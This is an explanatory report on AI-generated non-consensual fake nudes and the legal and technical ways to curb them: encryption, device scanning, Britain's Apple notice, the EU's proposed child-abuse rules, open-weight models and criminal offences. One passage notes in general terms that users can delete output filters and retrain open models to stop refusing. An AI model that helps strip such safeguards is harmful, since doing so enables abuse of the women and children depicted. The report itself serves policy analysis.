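Ordinary Telegram conversations, or cloud chats, use what Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* calls client-server encryption. The phone encrypts the message and Telegram's server decrypts it, so Telegram can read it but someone tapping the connection cannot. Users can also choose a "secret chat" with one other person, in which only the two devices hold the keys. The *End-to-End Encryption FAQ* explains that secret chats are not part of Telegram's cloud.

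| Type of conversation | Can the platform read it? | What the platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel, which broadcasts to any number of followers | Yes, and so can anyone who opens it | Delete posts or close the channel |
| Bot | Yes, including the photos customers send and the images they get back | Test the bot and close its account |
| Ordinary cloud chat | Yes | Check for known abuse images, delete messages, answer a court order |
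| Telegram secret chat, or any Signal chat | No | Hand over account data, act on users' reports, close accounts |

Customers send photos to nudify bots through Telegram's servers, and the fake nudes come back the same way. Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" don't work with bots, so Telegram can access these images. A moderator could also test a bot with an artificial picture, as researchers do. Encryption therefore doesn't excuse Telegram for hosting the 50 or more nudify bots that Wired found in 2024. Telegram removed them after Wired asked about them, evidently without needing new technology.

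Telegram says it splits its data among servers in different countries. Outsiders can't check this because the company keeps its server code secret, as Sarkis Darbinyan of the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda points out in The Insider's *Durov's anatomical theater*. Splitting the data might stop one government from seizing all of it, but Telegram can still reassemble it whenever a user opens a chat.

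Telegram is able to read many messages that its staff never review. It carries far too many for them to check, and most people would object if employees browsed their private chats. But bots' names and descriptions are public, and Telegram can search them to find many of the bots that offer to undress women.

### What remains possible when a platform can't read the messages

An end-to-end encrypted app still has some information about its users. Signal keeps very little, and has answered American subpoenas with only the dates an account was opened and last connected. WhatsApp keeps more, including IP addresses that may lead police to a suspect. A government that asks either company for old messages will get nothing, but it may get account data.

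The people in a chat can also report it. Their phones hold the readable messages, and WhatsApp's report button sends the company up to five recent ones. A girl who sees a fake nude of a classmate in a school group can alert WhatsApp without weakening anyone's encryption. Public groups are easier to monitor because moderators and police can join them through the same links as everyone else.

Police can investigate without the platform's help too. In October 2024 a British court jailed a man for 18 years for crimes that included using AI to turn photos of real children into abuse images. Police caught him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer. Officers can also search a seized phone or hack a suspect's device, although hacking relies on security flaws that the manufacturer would want to fix.

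None of this works well against a closed group whose members all want the images. Nobody reports anything, and police may not know the group exists. Governments can instead have the phone check images before encrypting them, or make the company change its encryption.

### Scanning on the device

Client-side scanning checks a picture on the user's own phone. In the simplest version, the app computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. If it finds a match, the app can block or report the picture. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

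Matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified. A fake nude that a teenager has just made isn't on any list, so matching would miss it. Once the victim had reported the image, matching could stop people from sharing it again. StopNCII, run by the charity SWGfL, already lets adults fingerprint their intimate images on their own devices, and participating platforms use the fingerprints to find copies.

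To catch new images, the phone would need a classifier, software that estimates what a picture shows. Even an accurate one would raise many false alarms, because fake nudes are a tiny share of all photos. Suppose people send 10 million photos, of which 1,000 are fake nudes. If the classifier finds 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other photos, it flags 900 fakes and about 10,000 innocent pictures:

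900 ÷ (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%

These percentages are only illustrative. In practice, a classifier would also have to distinguish a fake nude from a real one that an adult willingly sent to a partner. The pictures may look the same, and software cannot determine from an image whether the person in it consented.

### Britain's demand to Apple

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting applies end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including photos. Only the customer's devices hold the keys, so Apple can't decrypt that data even if police have a warrant.

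In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to give investigators access to users' data. *The Washington Post* revealed the order on 7 February. According to FIPR's *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), it covered Apple's users worldwide. Apple would not build the access, and on 24 February it stopped offering its optional iCloud encryption setting to new users in Britain. Computer Weekly reported that a later court document suggested the order covered all data in iCloud, not only data protected by that setting, but the document relied on "assumed facts" that the government had not confirmed.

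In August 2025 the US government said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain then issued another, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. It reportedly applied only to British users, but the digital rights group EFF (2025) said this did not make it any better.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first challenge that October. Apple brought a second in 2026, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), which is bringing a separate case against the notices with Privacy International. On 19 November the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirming this would damage national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served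 Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the tribunal will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

Martin also notes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting, since it can still open British accounts when it receives a warrant. Customers elsewhere kept the protection, so the British government got a change that applies only in Britain, which is roughly what Ofcom gets from a geoblock.

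Access to iCloud could help police prove that a suspect had made fake nudes. But it wouldn't shut down the service used to make them, and police need a suspect before they can ask for access to an account. The government has published no figures on how many abuse cases the notice has helped to solve.

### The security objection and the child-protection reply

Security experts argue that a company can't build a way into encrypted data that only honest officials will use. An employee could abuse it, or a foreign intelligence service could break in. In 2024 hackers linked to China got into American phone companies and copied information that the companies had collected for court-ordered surveillance. A limit to British users doesn't reassure EFF because once Apple had a way to open accounts for Britain, other governments could demand the same access, including some that jail their critics.

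Device scanning raises a similar danger. A user can't tell which images a list of fingerprints covers, so a government could add a banned political cartoon without changing the software. Cryptographers and other security specialists warned in 2021 that checking images on every phone would be mass interception in practice, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Encryption also protects people from the abuse these measures are meant to stop, since a woman's real intimate photos are safer when only she can open her backup.

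Weakening encryption may also not help catch the worst offenders if they switch apps, as some offenders in South Korea did after Telegram began to help police. Two senior technical officials from the British intelligence agency GCHQ argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about a system for accessing their messages. Both views could be right if only the more careful criminals switch.

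Child-protection groups reply that encryption also harms people. A young child can't be expected to report an abuser, and the members of an abuse ring won't report each other, so automated checks may be the only way anyone finds out. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, says the technology for matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. A platform that adopts end-to-end encryption can no longer run these checks on its servers, so it receives fewer warnings, even though children may be suffering just as much abuse.

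The British government also argues that judges can already authorise police to search a suspect's home or car, and that elected governments, not technology companies, should decide such matters. It says the notice only requires Apple to keep helping police as it has for years. This last argument is a good one, because Apple still holds the keys for customers who never turned on the optional setting and evidently considers that safe enough to offer. But the people who turn it on are often those with the most to fear from someone getting into their data, such as journalists and victims of stalking.

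The case for scanning private messages is strongest for known images of child abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere and leave little to interpret. It is much weaker for fake nudes of adults. A government would probably reduce those more by getting Telegram to close public bots than by reading private chats, and it would put far fewer people's privacy at risk.

### The EU proposal on child abuse material

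The EU has been arguing about the same questions since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics call "Chat Control". The first draft included scanning encrypted messages on users' devices. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Parliament and the member states began negotiating in December 2025.

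Companies may voluntarily scan unencrypted messages under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as doing so. Telegram isn't on the list, though it can read its cloud chats. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception, and it lapsed on 3 April, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The EU restored it in July, this time excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*.

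If some companies stopped scanning during the gap between April and July and others didn't, monthly figures from each could show how many abuse reports depend on scanning.

The negotiators still disagree about the permanent rules. At least nine countries want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. Parliament would allow searches only for known images, only among particular suspects and only with a judge's approval. A newly generated AI image can't match a list of known ones, so Parliament's version would miss it. The broader version might catch it but would also produce more false alarms.

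Encrypted messages had provisionally been dropped from the talks. Then a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which is leading the negotiations for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices. The change would not by itself force an unwilling app such as Signal to scan messages this way.

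The next round of talks is due on 8 December. The Internet Watch Foundation has urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. If the talks fail, the temporary exception will continue. The regulation concerns child abuse, so it would do little for adults depicted in fake nudes.

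### Models on people's own computers

When someone uses Grok, the request goes to xAI's servers, so xAI can change what the model does for every customer at once. An open-weight model runs on whatever computer holds a copy, even one without an internet connection. A court could order the developer to stop offering the model for download, but that would not affect copies people already had.

Mantzarlis found that at least two nudify sites send photos to a model they label as Alibaba's Qwen, though they may have mislabelled or modified it. If the sites rent access to Qwen from another company, that company can cut them off. If they run their own copy, neither Alibaba nor anyone else can switch off the model, but regulators can still act against the site's host, domain name and payments. An open-weight model is much harder to control on a private computer, where there is no public website to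 act against.

#### How many models imitate real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) studied model variants made to imitate particular people. Each is usually a small add-on file that adjusts a general image model. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Using public records from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large site for sharing AI models, Hawkins found almost 35,000 of these variants, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The variants imitated people ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% targeted women.

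Many of the variants signalled that they were meant for making sexual images without consent, but the total includes some that people may have used for other things. The count omits files that people exchange privately, as well as general tools that can undress anyone in a photo without a separate file for each victim.

After losing its card processor, Civitai banned models of real people in the same month that Hawkins published the study. The study's figures therefore describe the market before the ban, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. A new count could show whether the variants had moved to other sites, but not how many people still used old copies.

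### Hosts, makers and users

The sites that distribute models can at least limit new downloads. Hugging Face changed its terms in late 2025, after eSafety warned that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to prevent people from using it to make such material or pro-terror content. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to enforce the terms, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

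This change applies to all account holders, so eSafety's intervention may also protect people outside Australia. But eSafety didn't describe any new duty covering fake nudes of adults or say how many models Hugging Face had removed. The new terms will also work only if they are enforced, and an uploader can describe an abusive model as an ordinary photo editor.

Model makers can add safeguards before release, but users of an open-weight model can delete an output filter and may be able to train the model to stop refusing requests. Removing sexual images from the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns to make them. Users can still add that ability by training the model on images they supply.

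Stability AI tried this in 2022, when it removed most nudity from the training data for version 2 of its image model, Stable Diffusion. Many users complained and kept using the earlier version, which they already had. Safeguards may therefore be more effective in a model that is clearly better than the old ones, since people then have a reason to switch.

The EU's ban on nudify systems requires reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse that is possible without "significant technical modification". Courts may have to decide whether using an add-on file that takes 15 minutes to make counts as such a modification. If it doesn't, developers will have to plan for such files when they release a model.

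#### Offences for users and toolmakers

Criminal law can apply to a person who makes fake intimate images at home, at least in theory. Britain's offence of creating such an image applies whether the person used a website or their own computer. South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act covers publication, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and never shares it doesn't break that law.

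EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 on an updated directive that creates new technological offences involving child sexual abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Each country must change its own law to implement the directive, so the new offences will take time to reach the courts.

Police rarely learn of an image that never leaves the computer where someone made it. Most cases will begin when the maker shares or sells the image, or when police search a device for another reason. This limits how many people police can catch under a creation offence, but the offence can still protect victims, because the harm is often greatest when classmates or colleagues see the image.

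Offences that target toolmakers should work best against someone who sells a modified model, because a seller has to advertise it. Someone who gives away the same file anonymously leaves fewer traces. South Korea's thousands of arrests show that police can find many offenders, but not how many others the law has deterred. Britain's tool offence is too new to have produced useful figures.

### How much abuse passes through services that governments can reach

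Nobody has measured what share of fake sexual images comes from websites, apps and bots, and what share people make on their own computers. The available figures suggest that many more people use the public services. The ten biggest nudify sites had about 38 million visits in October 2026. Hawkins's 15 million downloads took place over about 30 months, an average of 500,000 a month:

15 million ÷ 30 = 500,000

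That is about 76 visits for every download, but a visitor may leave without making anything, while someone who downloads a model can use it thousands of times. If every visit produced one image, each download would need to produce 76 images to equal the visits' output, which isn't many for a committed user.

The choice between a public service and a privately run model probably depends on the type of offender. A teenager with a phone will usually pick a website, app or bot that returns a picture in seconds. An adult who collects abuse images of children has more reason to learn how to run a model privately. Most people who make fake nudes on impulse may therefore use public services, while those services may produce a smaller share of the abuse images of children.

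The share sets an upper limit on what enforcement against services can achieve. Suppose 80% of the abuse passes through services that governments can reach. If enforcement stops 44% of it, as in the earlier example of a blocked nudify site, total abuse falls by about 35%:

0.80 × 0.44 ≈ 0.35

If the share is only 50%, the same enforcement reduces total abuse by 22%. Even perfect enforcement could not prevent the other half without catching the users themselves, and some customers of the services that were shut down would start running models at home.

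The limit will probably fall as ordinary laptops and phones can run better image models. It may fall slowly, because most people prefer a service that somebody else maintains. Police could track the change by recording whether each suspect used a website, an app, a bot or a model on their own computer, but no country appears to publish those figures.
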